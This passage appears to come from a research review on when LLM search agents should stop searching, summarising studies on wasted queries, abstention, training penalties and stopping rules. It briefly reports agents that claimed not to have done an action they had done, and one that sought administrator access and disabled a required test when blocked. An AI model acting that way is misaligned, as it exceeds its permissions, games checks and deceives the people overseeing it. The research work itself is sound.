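The figures somewhat overstate the waste, because a search can be useful without finding a labeled document. An agent looking for a US state that fits several clues may need to rule out Texas first, and a search that does so may count as adding nothing. But many searches really are wasted. Some exactly repeat earlier ones, and *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents also keep querying sources they have judged useless.

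Excerpts from search results filled 66% to 85% of the agents' context, while the pages they opened took up only 2% to 16%. Tongyi DeepResearch had the highest share of excerpts, which is largely why it ran out of context so often. Liu and Zhu suggest removing duplicate excerpts and dropping old ones whose evidence the agent has already used. They did not test this, and an agent may repeat a search once its results are gone.

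### Repeats, new angles and parallel queries

Liu and Zhu also compared each query with the one before it, dividing the number of words the two shared by the total number of distinct words across both. They counted a query as a repeat if it scored at least 0.85 and as a new angle if it scored below 0.25.

| Agent | Repeats | New angles | Queries per search turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.0% | 46.6% | 1.00 |
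| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.5% | 58.3% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.4% | 44.1% | 1.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 55.9% | 1.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.8% | 70.1% | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.0% | 47.5% | 1.87 |

On the same question, agents that made more near-identical queries were slightly less likely to retrieve a gold document, but only gpt-oss-120b made many such queries. The link was no longer statistically significant once Liu and Zhu accounted for which agent was searching, so it may only reflect that a weak agent repeats itself.

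The measure also misses many rewordings. If "employees" is changed to "staff" in the shipyard query, the two versions share three of their five distinct words, so the score is only 0.6 and the second query doesn't count as a repeat.

In CodeGym, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found near-duplicate calls more often in successful runs. The tools probably explain the difference. When an agent reads a grid, changing one number in the call returns a different cell, but changing one word in a search query often returns the same documents.

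Agents that tried more new angles were not less accurate. Kimi K2.6 changed direction most often and was the second most accurate agent. In one question, agents had to name a state's official bird from clues that included the height ranking of a building in the capital and the year the governor married. Kimi K2.6 checked one state after another until it reached Idaho and correctly answered the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighboring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India and interpreted the other clues to fit. It wrongly answered with a Himalayan bird after 38 searches, one more than Kimi K2.6 used.

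On another question, the same habits led to the opposite result. GLM 5.1 focused on one person in a chain of clues and worked from there to the answer in 37 searches. Kimi K2.6 jumped between guesses for 90 searches and never identified that person. Overall, GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi K2.6 wrong on 109 questions, and the reverse happened on 68.

Agents that sent several queries in one turn were slightly more likely to answer correctly, even when the comparison was within the same agent and at the same amount of gold evidence. Sending queries together saves turns, but not necessarily searches. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) describes an agent that averaged 60.4 steps and reached 44.6% accuracy on BrowseComp, while another agent, MiroThinker, took 206.0 steps and reached 41.2%. But the first agent made 3.5 calls per step, or about 211 in total, so it probably searched about as much as MiroThinker.

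### Does long search cause wrong answers?

In Liu and Zhu's experiments, runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one. Agents found their last new evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later in the wrong runs than in the right ones, so most of the extra length came after they had stopped finding anything new.

This pattern could arise even if long searches do no harm. In between 48% and 64% of the wrong runs, the agent never retrieved a gold document. It had good reason to keep searching because it didn't have the answer, and stopping it sooner would mostly have produced a wrong answer sooner. Liu and Zhu therefore interpret much of the extra length as a result of failed retrieval.

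When agents disagreed on the same question, those that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average. But they had also found far more of the gold evidence, so they may have stopped earlier because they had the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether searching longer causes wrong answers.

The link between effort and success can also be very weak. *LongSearchEval* (2026) compared eleven measures of search behavior with the outcomes of 1,600 runs by 16 models. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for the number of web addresses in the final answer.

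A cap on searches looks almost free in Liu and Zhu's estimate. If the cap is $K$ episodes, they calculate the accuracy that an agent would keep as

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_K = \frac{C_{\leq K} + C_{\text{none}}}{N}$$

Here $C_{\leq K}$ is the number of correct runs that had retrieved a gold document by episode $K$, $C_{\text{none}}$ is the number of correct runs that never retrieved one, and $N$ is the number of questions. A cap of 20 episodes keeps 86.3% to 92.4% of each agent's accuracy, and a cap of 40 keeps 97.0% to 99.8%.

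But Liu and Zhu didn't stop any agents at episode 20. Their estimate assumes that each agent would have given the same answer if stopped there, and they acknowledge that real accuracy may be lower. An agent might have the gold document at episode 18 but need five more searches to recognize it. The formula also treats every correct run without a gold document as unaffected by the cap, although the agent may have pieced the answer together from pages it found after episode 20.

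Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, tested this more directly. At every step, they copied the run and asked the copy for an answer, while the original continued undisturbed. In one example, an agent answered after 23 steps, although it could have given the answer at step 8. Four of the seven agents were close to their final accuracy after several steps, and a fifth tended to stop once it had the answer. The other two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch, kept improving gradually, so stopping them early would have meant fewer correct answers.

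Soudani and colleagues also built a controller that tracks how many parts of the question the agent has covered and how many of its results are new. On BrowseComp-Plus, agents using the controller made 14 fewer searches on average, and average accuracy rose by 3%. The controller can redirect a search as well as end it, so the gain may not come from stopping earlier.

Still, long search does cause some failures, most clearly when the agent has what it needs and never answers. Pagadala and colleagues ran Nemotron 51 times with the decisive passage already in its context, and in 19 of those runs it used up its search budget and gave no answer.

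Searching can also lead an agent away from an answer it could have given from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) stripped the BrowseComp-Plus collection of every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The table shows how often models got a question right at least once in four attempts.

| Model | From memory, without search | With search, supporting documents removed |
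|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers controlled what the agents could find, so the drop is good evidence that fruitless searching can lead agents to give fewer correct answers. It doesn't show how many correct answers were replaced by wrong ones, because some agents may have declined to answer, which is reasonable when no source supports an answer.

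Agents that missed the gold documents succeeded 2.2% of the time, which Liu and Zhu take to mean that agents almost never answer these questions from memory. But in the *LiveBrowseComp* test, three of the same models knew quite a few of the answers and failed to give most of them once they searched, so searching may partly explain the low success rate.

### Questions that have no answer

An agent can't find out who won the 2030 World Cup, however many times it searches. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half had no proper answer, and the researchers paired these with similar questions that did. The models could run up to ten searches per question.

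| Type of question | Example without an answer | Correctly declined, without → with search | Similar questions answered correctly, without → with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 65.0% → 60.4% | 40.7% → 60.2% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% → 60.7% | 50.8% → 65.3% |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% → 22.0% | 73.8% → 80.6% |

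Search helped the models answer questions but made them worse at declining unanswerable ones. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and only 27.5% with it. The rate for the other eight models fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, though one of them improved slightly. All nine models are old, so newer ones may behave differently.

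Xie and colleagues then varied the search limit for one model, o4-mini, from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Because they changed only the limit, this is better evidence that more searching causes errors than a comparison of long and short runs would be.

They measure the price of a correct response, which can be a right answer or a justified refusal, in tokens:

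$$\text{cost per correct response} = \frac{\sum \left(g + 0.25\,x + 500\,s\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question, $g$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x$ the number it reads and $s$ the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. Without search, o4-mini had a cost of 722 tokens and an overall accuracy of 57.4%. With a limit of three searches, the cost rose to 4,661 tokens and accuracy to 60.9%. Raising the limit to 19 nearly doubled the cost, to 9,120 tokens, and accuracy fell slightly to 60.1%. The trend is more reliable than the exact amounts, since the same paper gives a much lower cost for o4-mini in its main results.

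The documents that models retrieve may explain why they often fail to decline unanswerable questions. People write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows. When the models searched on unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents they retrieved indicated that there was no answer. Six of the models declined about 90% of the time or more when all the documents indicated this, but the models declined less than 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support some answer. An agent that finds no statement either way can easily take that as a reason to search again.

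Whether a search is too long also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Xie and colleagues point out that stopping early suits a casual conversation, while legal research may require looking at everything.

### Tasks that an agent should decline

An agent that fails to decline can do more damage when it can also send money or cancel bookings. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent can complete one version as asked, but a single change makes it wrong to go ahead with the other. For example, a user asks for a briefing on the approved 2024 version of a policy document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. The agent should refuse or ask the user what to do.

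On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete but only 59.1% of those they should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions of a task right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero on this measure. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model better at declining than at acting, so being good at finishing tasks doesn't make an agent good at recognizing when to stop.

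More information would often not have helped. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem appeared only while the agent was working, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool result and continued anyway. In other cases, the agent checked too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven of the models canceled it before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

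An agent that avoids doing harm may still not tell the user why. In 17.8% of the tasks that agents should have declined, they took no harmful action but never clearly refused or asked a question. In another 2.6%, they carried out the action and then told the user that they had not.

### How training makes search a habit

Many search agents learn through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. This reward encourages useful searches but doesn't penalize useless ones, so the agent has little reason to limit its searching. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by training step 50, an agent trained this way searched on almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence.

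To discourage excessive searching, Tang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each search. The agent gave up necessary searches along with unnecessary ones, and training collapsed at around step 250. A fixed rule also becomes outdated as the model learns. The share of questions it could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Their method, SAAS, checks what the current model needs for each question. The model attempts the question several times with search and several times without, and the software counts the correct answers in each group. It then sets a penalty for a run with $N$ searches:

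| Result of the attempts | What it suggests | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At least two correct without search | Search is unnecessary | $\alpha N$ |
| None correct without search, some correct with it | Search is necessary | $\alpha \max(0,\, N - N_{\min})$ |
| Anything else | Unclear | None |

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct run. If the correct runs used two, three and five searches, the run with two loses nothing, and the run with five loses $3\alpha$.

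Tang and colleagues apply the penalty only when the answer is completely right, so the agent can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer. They start training without the penalty to give the agent time to learn how to search, and add it once accuracy stops improving.

They compared SAAS with other trained agents on seven sets of questions, using two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | Accuracy, 3B | Searches, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Searches, 7B |
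|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| StepSearch | 38.7% | 1.69 | 47.6% | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

On the smaller model, SAAS was the most accurate and searched the least. On the larger one, it was slightly less accurate than HiPRAG but used less than half as many searches. But on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, SAAS scored about eight or nine points below HiPRAG at both sizes.

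Delaying the penalty and updating the checks both improved accuracy. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalty from the start, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When they decided before training which questions needed search and never updated those decisions, it fell to 42.8%.

These questions need only one or two searches, so the results may not carry over to long research tasks. The standard for a sufficient search is also very low, because $N_{\min}$ comes from the correct run with the fewest searches. If one run guesses correctly after a single search, another run that checks the answer against a source with independent evidence loses reward for searching more. An agent trained this way on harder questions might learn to skip the checks that protect users from a single mistaken source.

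### When persistence pays off

Some questions do take a lot of searching. *LoHoSearch* (2026) is a set of questions designed to be harder than BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 10.0% of them correctly, compared with 58.8% on BrowseComp. The model's median correct run took 59 tool calls, compared with 26 on BrowseComp. Many of those calls may have been unnecessary, but a cap on tool calls that seems to lose few correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus could lose many more here.

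A larger budget can also make the same agent more accurate. When *Search More, Think Less* increased its agent's budget, the average number of steps rose from 60.4 to 150.7, and accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 44.6% to 48.6%. Whether four more correct answers per hundred justify two and a half times as many steps depends on the user.

Stopping too early remains common, especially among small models. In *HALT* (2026), a separate model checked whether an agent had evidence for every part of a question. By that standard, an agent with 7 billion parameters stopped too soon on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the question set. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), giving up or answering too early accounted for 75.1% of failures in one model that searches through images and 85.4% in another.

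Training can teach an agent to search more on some tasks and less on others. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), successive stages of training lengthened the average run on BrowseComp from 54.0 to 75.3 steps. The last stage shortened runs on two other benchmarks, where questions rarely need such long chains of searches.

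## Can an agent be told, trained or forced to stop at the right point?

A fixed limit on calls that suits easy questions will cut hard ones short, so a good stopping point has to depend on what the agent has found so far. In principle, the agent should make another call as long as the expected gain justifies the extra time and compute. But agents often recognize that a source has stopped helping and keep using it anyway.

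### When is one more call worth its cost?

Suppose an agent is searching a source that initially has a 0.2 chance of being dead, meaning it will never return anything useful. A live source returns something useful half the time. The agent's chance of answering correctly is 0.16 if it answers now and 0.6 after a useful result. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each call subtracts 0.05.

Every useless result makes it more likely that the source is dead. After $n$ of them in a row, the probability that it is still live is

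$$L_n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5^n}{0.8 \times 0.5^n + 0.2}$$

The next call returns something useful with probability $0.5\,L_n$, and a useful result raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.44. The net gain from the call is therefore

$$G_n = 0.5\,L_n \times 0.44 - 0.05$$

| Useless results in a row | Chance that the source is live | Chance that the next result is useful | Net gain from another call |
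|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The agent should stop after four useless results. Planning several calls ahead would not change this, because each further useless result lowers the gain from another call.

The stopping point depends on these numbers. If the penalty for each call is only 0.01, the agent should stop after seven useless results. If the agent has a 0.4 chance of answering correctly from memory, another call after two useless results gains nothing on balance. If there is no penalty for calls, the gain never falls below zero, so the agent may as well search until its deadline.

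The statistician Abraham Wald published the theory behind this kind of decision in 1945. In his sequential tests, an observer updates the odds between two hypotheses after each observation and stops once the odds cross one of two limits. In the example, the odds that the source is dead start at 1 to 4 and double with each useless result, reaching 4 to 1 after four. The agent should give up when the odds pass about 3.4 to 1. A single useful result shows that the source isn't dead, since a dead source never returns one.

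### Do agents act on their own judgments?

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tests whether agents follow this logic. The example's price of 0.05 and 0.16 chance of success match the paper's experiments, but the other numbers are made up.

The researchers gave agents questions from HotpotQA, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, including its answer. To make the search tool fail, they replaced its result with a paragraph from another question's collection. The tool failed throughout some runs and worked throughout others. In the rest, it recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result onward. An agent that always gave up early would miss useful results when the tool recovered, while one that never gave up would waste its actions when the tool kept failing.

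The researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the last result was useful, so that the question wouldn't influence its next action in the original run. The agent answered in one word. For most unaided runs, they asked the question afterward by replaying the record.

Wherever the researchers recorded these judgments, agents called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most agents also recognized useful results, calling a paragraph with necessary facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first retrieved it. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

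Five of the seven agents rarely acted on these judgments:

| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

That is at most 7% of questions for any of the five. Otherwise, the agents nearly always searched until their budget ran out. Yet when the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it answered 114 of its 284 questions correctly. The three smallest models would have been right 15% to 17% of the time if they had answered then, but were actually right 0.5% to 6.5% of the time. These figures include only sources that did not recover after five failures.

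Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of another search, which might explain why it kept going. But Qwen2.5-7B kept going even though it overestimated its chances of answering correctly right away, and Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favored answering.

### Why compare agents at the same step?

An agent that always answers at step six can look as if it is responding to evidence. If the source has failed from the start, the number of useless results has been growing with the number of steps. The researchers therefore compared the chance of answering after two different histories at the same step:

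$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

The agent itself judges which results are "useless" or "useful". $\Delta$ is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero for one that stops at a fixed step or at the deadline. A simulated agent that always answered at the sixth action scored zero on this measure, but +0.50 on a simpler measure that did not account for the step.

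A negative $\Delta$ isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that has already found something useful has a good reason to answer. A further analysis separated this effect from the response to useless results, and found that each additional result judged useless lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

### Telling the agent more

The researchers then tried several additions to the prompt:

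- Permission to answer from memory.
- A budget of eight actions with a countdown, a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong, and the same permission.
- A rule to answer after five useless results in a row, also with the permission.
- A price of 0.05 per call, added to the budget.
- A running count of the agent's own useless judgments, with a request to weigh continuing against answering.

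Finally, they had the harness enforce the rule. After five useless judgments in a row, it removed the search tools for that turn, so the agent could only answer. The table shows $\Delta$ for the four open models.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
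| Stated rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Stated price | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Visible count | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | – |
| Enforced rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Given permission, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often too early. When the source recovered after three failures, it answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the stated rule, and only partly. The three smallest models did not stop on the count even when they could see it, so they weren't merely losing track.

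The enforced rule has a positive $\Delta$ by design, so its usefulness depends on whether agents answered more questions correctly. The table gives average success across the six kinds of source behavior.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
| Stated budget | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
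| Stated rule | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Stated price | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Visible count | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | – |
| Enforced rule | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

A stated budget worked about as well as the enforced rule, and much better for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too early. But the three smallest models mostly used the whole budget before answering. When the researchers doubled it to 16 actions, these models typically answered questions with a failing source at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, making roughly twice as many calls with no benefit. Under the enforced rule, doubling the budget did not change when the agents answered.

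A developer who pays little for calls may not mind this waste and can state a budget without enforcing it. The enforced rule matters more when calls are expensive or a long run fills the context window.

The rule also adds three to five short model calls per question, because it asks the agent for a judgment after every result. The harness can avoid most of these calls by looking for phrases in the agent's written reasoning that dismiss the result. This worked about as well as asking for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote a judgment down. A crude check that counted a result as useless if its opening contained fewer than a quarter of the question's main words also did about as well as the agents' own judgments.

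### Where the enforced rule may not work

These experiments simulated failures with unrelated paragraphs, which are easy to recognize as useless. When the researchers instead used paragraphs that were on topic but didn't help, the four open models called them useless 84% to 97% of the time. After five such judgments in a row, the unaided agents answered 2% to 23% of questions, so the gap was smaller but still large.

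The threshold of five also suited these sources because they recovered after at most three failures. In an additional test, the source recovered after five failures, just as the rule forced an answer. Success was 21 points lower with the rule than without it for Qwen3-8B, and 14 points lower for Qwen3-32B. An answer from memory can also be out of date. In the shipyard run, an agent that stopped searching and gave a headcount remembered from training could be even further off than the press release.

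Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception to the pattern because, even unaided, it stopped partly in response to the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. This comparison relies on when the failures began because the researchers had not saved most of the model's judgments. Still, Sonnet 5 used up its budget on 29 of the 65 dead-source questions where the enforced rule would have applied. The rule raised its success on dead sources from 40% to 51%, but the overall gain of 2.2 points, on only 100 questions, could be due to chance.

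More reasoning did not solve the problem for Qwen3-32B. With its reasoning mode on, it answered from memory on 97% of questions with a dead source, up from 11% with it off. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions where the source recovered after two failures. Search-R1, which was trained to search, was no more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one. The strongest current models were not tested and may do better.

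### Giving the agent a way to hand over

An agent may keep trying because its tools offer no acceptable way to say that it is stuck. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Stop* with ImpasseBench, a set of 102 software repair tasks. They changed the environment to block the agent, for example by preventing it from writing to the folder it had to edit. The tasks themselves were solvable, but in many cases only someone outside could remove the obstacle.

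In one run, the agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a read-only folder. By the fifth step, it had failed to edit the file, learned that it lacked the necessary permissions and failed to change them. It still retried the edit, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the test that the fix had to pass. It stopped only when its budget ran out.

For each obstacle, the researchers defined in advance which observations would show that the agent needed help. On tasks that required outside help, the agents made these observations in 98.6% of runs, and 33.5% of all runs ended because the budget ran out. The agents had 80 steps and typically had the necessary evidence after seven or eight. They may not have understood it, because the researchers checked what was in the record and did not ask the agents to judge it.

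Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share of runs that ran out of budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share in which the agent made unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords, after the evidence was available fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The experiment added the tool and the instructions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Agents also handed over a few tasks because of temporary faults that another try would have cleared.

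Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so Chen and colleagues had the harness check for the evidence and prompt the agent to review what work remained. On separate tasks, the share it eventually solved once the environment was working again rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. However, 35.7% of the agents' requests for help only partly described what they had done and whether they had tested it, so stopping in time did not ensure a useful report.

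### What developers tell agents

Developers mostly rely on instructions, and their advice has changed as the models have. OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-5 says the model gathers information thoroughly by default and suggests ways to restrain it. One sample coding prompt tells the agent to stop searching when it can name the exact content to change, or when about 70% of the top results point to the same area. A stricter prompt allows at most two tool calls and permits an answer "even if it might not be fully correct". The guide calls this clause an escape hatch because it lets the agent act while still uncertain.

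Agreement among results is a reasonable sign that a coding agent has found the right file, but it would be a poor stopping rule for the shipyard question, because the two articles that agreed relied on the same original evidence.

The same guide has an opposite prompt for developers who want more persistence. It tells the agent to continue until it has completely resolved the request and never to stop because of uncertainty. An agent with a broken search tool could follow this instruction until its budget runs out.

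Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found that GPT-5 no longer needed a similar instruction that older models had needed. Cursor's prompt told the model to be "THOROUGH" and get the "FULL picture" before replying. On small tasks, GPT-5 often searched repeatedly when its existing knowledge would have been enough. Cursor softened the wording and reported that the model then made better decisions about when to search, though the guide gives no figures.

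OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* replaces the fixed number of calls with a set of conditions it calls a retrieval budget. The agent starts with one broad search and searches again only for specific reasons, such as a missing date, a document it has to read or an important claim that lacks support. After each result, it checks whether it can answer the main question with useful evidence. The guide also warns that setting the model to reason harder can lead to unnecessary searching if the stopping criteria are weak.

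These conditions would have given the shipyard agent a reason to open the article about job cuts, because the user asked about today and the agent had no current figure. But none of them requires the agent to find a second independent source, so it can stop once it has one citable page for a claim.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* includes a template for tasks in which the model writes a program to call its tools. The developer fills in a stopping condition and a maximum number of retries, and the template adds an instruction not to repeat completed calls. OpenAI also advises keeping prompts short. In a sample of its internal coding tests, shorter prompts raised scores by about 10% to 15% and reduced the text used by 41% to 66%. These tests did not isolate the effect of instructions about stopping, but they are a good reason not to add a new rule for every fault.

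More recent advice deals mostly with agents that stop too soon. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The suggested prompts therefore encourage it to finish the task. They restrain it only in testing, where it should not repeat a passed check unless there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

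OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide for its newest models, goes further in the same direction and sets no search budget. It tells the agent to continue until it has accounted for every part of the request, and to check the result before finishing. The agent should stop to ask only if the scope changes significantly, something concrete blocks its progress, the user has to make a decision, or the next action is irreversible or destructive.

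"Concretely blocked" is the condition that matters most for a dead source, and the agent must decide when it applies. In the retrieval experiments, models detected that their results were useless but kept searching, so this condition may not be enough without a more specific rule. But the experiments used other models, and OpenAI's guides do not report how often its own models follow these instructions.

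The GPT-6.2 guide also warns that the model can lose access to its previous reasoning if the developer edits earlier parts of the conversation. The model may then repeat work, and no instruction can fix this.

### Training on pairs that differ in one answer

Training could teach an agent to recognize when it has enough information, but the agent can easily learn the wrong signal. Successful conversations tend to end after many questions, so an agent trained on them may learn to stop when the conversation is long.

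Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, tried to prevent this with pairs of nearly identical examples. Their main test was medical diagnosis. A simulated doctor questioned a simulated patient, and after each answer, a separate model attempted a diagnosis several times. The researchers built each pair in three steps:

1. They looked for a question whose answer raised the diagnostic success rate by at least 50 percentage points. At this point, the right decision was to stop.
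2. They replaced that last question and answer with others that left the success rate below 30%. Here, the right decision was to continue.
3. They had GPT-4o write a reason for each decision, then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the examples.

Suppose a patient has had sudden attacks of chest pain. Learning that the heart tests were normal might settle the diagnosis, while learning about the patient's diet might not. The two conversations are equally long, so the model has to learn from the patient's answers when to stop.

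After ordinary training, the model took the expected shortcut. In three example conversations, it became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. After training on the pairs, its chance of stopping rose sharply when the patient gave an important answer. The complete method also did better than asking a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin on skin conditions that were not in the training data.

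Training with written reasons had mixed results. On a test of 102 paired conversations, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs without reasons raised this to 84.9%, but training with reasons raised it only to 66.3%. The reasons did smooth out abrupt changes in the model's decisions. Liu and colleagues also found signs that the reasons helped the model generalize, but that test was very small.

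The trained model only decided when to stop, and another model asked the questions. Building the pairs also requires knowing the correct diagnosis and testing it after every answer. That is harder for open-ended research, which may have no single correct answer. SAAS, which penalizes unnecessary searches during training, also needs correct answers.

### Estimating what is still missing

An agent asked to find everything relevant on a topic needs some idea of how much it has missed. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this by hiding the contents of 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research. The agent saw only an article's opening summary and had to write queries to retrieve the rest. The researchers had the full text, so they could calculate exactly how much the agent found. The best agent on Wikipedia found 42.5% of the passages, and a different agent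 did best on the surveys, finding 29.2%.

When the scratchpad kept every query and result, the agents soon began to send similar queries. When it kept each retrieved passage only once, the agent built on GPT-oss-20b found 42.5% of the Wikipedia passages, up from 30.2%.

The researchers also gave the models prepared sets of passages and asked what share of the article each set contained. Four of the six models were less accurate than if they had given the average share every time. All six tended to overestimate the share when a set contained very little of the article, which is when an agent most needs to keep searching.

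Kim and colleagues corrected for this with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to put a margin around new estimates. Let $\hat{c}$ be the model's estimate and $c$ the true share. On a set of cases with known answers, they calculated the errors $|c-\hat{c}|$ and chose a margin $\hat{q}$ large enough to cover about 90% of them. The agent can then stop when

$$\hat{c} - \hat{q} \geq \delta$$

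where $\delta$ is the share that the user wants it to find. New cases fall within the margin about 90% of the time, provided they resemble the cases used to set it.

The margins were too wide to be of much use. The last column shows the most the rule could guarantee if the model estimated that it had found everything.

| Model | Margin on Wikipedia, in percentage points | Highest share the rule could promise |
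|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 38 | 62% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 46 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 57 | 43% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 74 | 26% |

Under this rule, therefore, none of these agents would ever stop for a user who wants at least 80% of the relevant information. The method accounts for the uncertainty in a poor estimate but can't make the estimate more precise. Better models may need smaller margins, though setting a margin for the open web would still require topics on which someone already knows all the relevant information.

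### Checking each part of the question

An outside check can use a list of what the question needs to determine when to stop, rather than rely on the agent's sense of being finished. *HALT* first breaks a question into the claims that an answer depends on. If the question is which of two directors is older, these would be their dates of birth. After each search, a small model compares the new sentences with each claim, and the harness ends the searching once every claim has a match.

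The check can also keep an agent from finishing. The 3-billion-parameter agent used up its search budget on 78% to 88% of questions, so *HALT* mainly helped by stopping it sooner. The 7-billion-parameter agent usually stopped by itself, often before it had evidence for every claim, and in those cases the researchers made it continue. For both sets of results below, a model wrote the claims from the question alone.

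| Question set | Searches saved, 3B agent | Gain in accuracy from continuing, 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17% | 2.8 points |
| HotpotQA | 18% | 7.1 points |
| MuSiQue | 2% | 3.6 points |

The 3B agent saved these searches with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers took the claims from the question sets' own annotations, the savings rose to 20–45%, so better lists of claims would make the method more useful.

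On HotpotQA questions where the 7B agent had stopped too early, continuing until every claim from the annotations had a match raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Continuing to the full budget raised it to 31.1%. Most of the improvement was on questions where the agent found the missing evidence, so the gain did not come simply from searching more.

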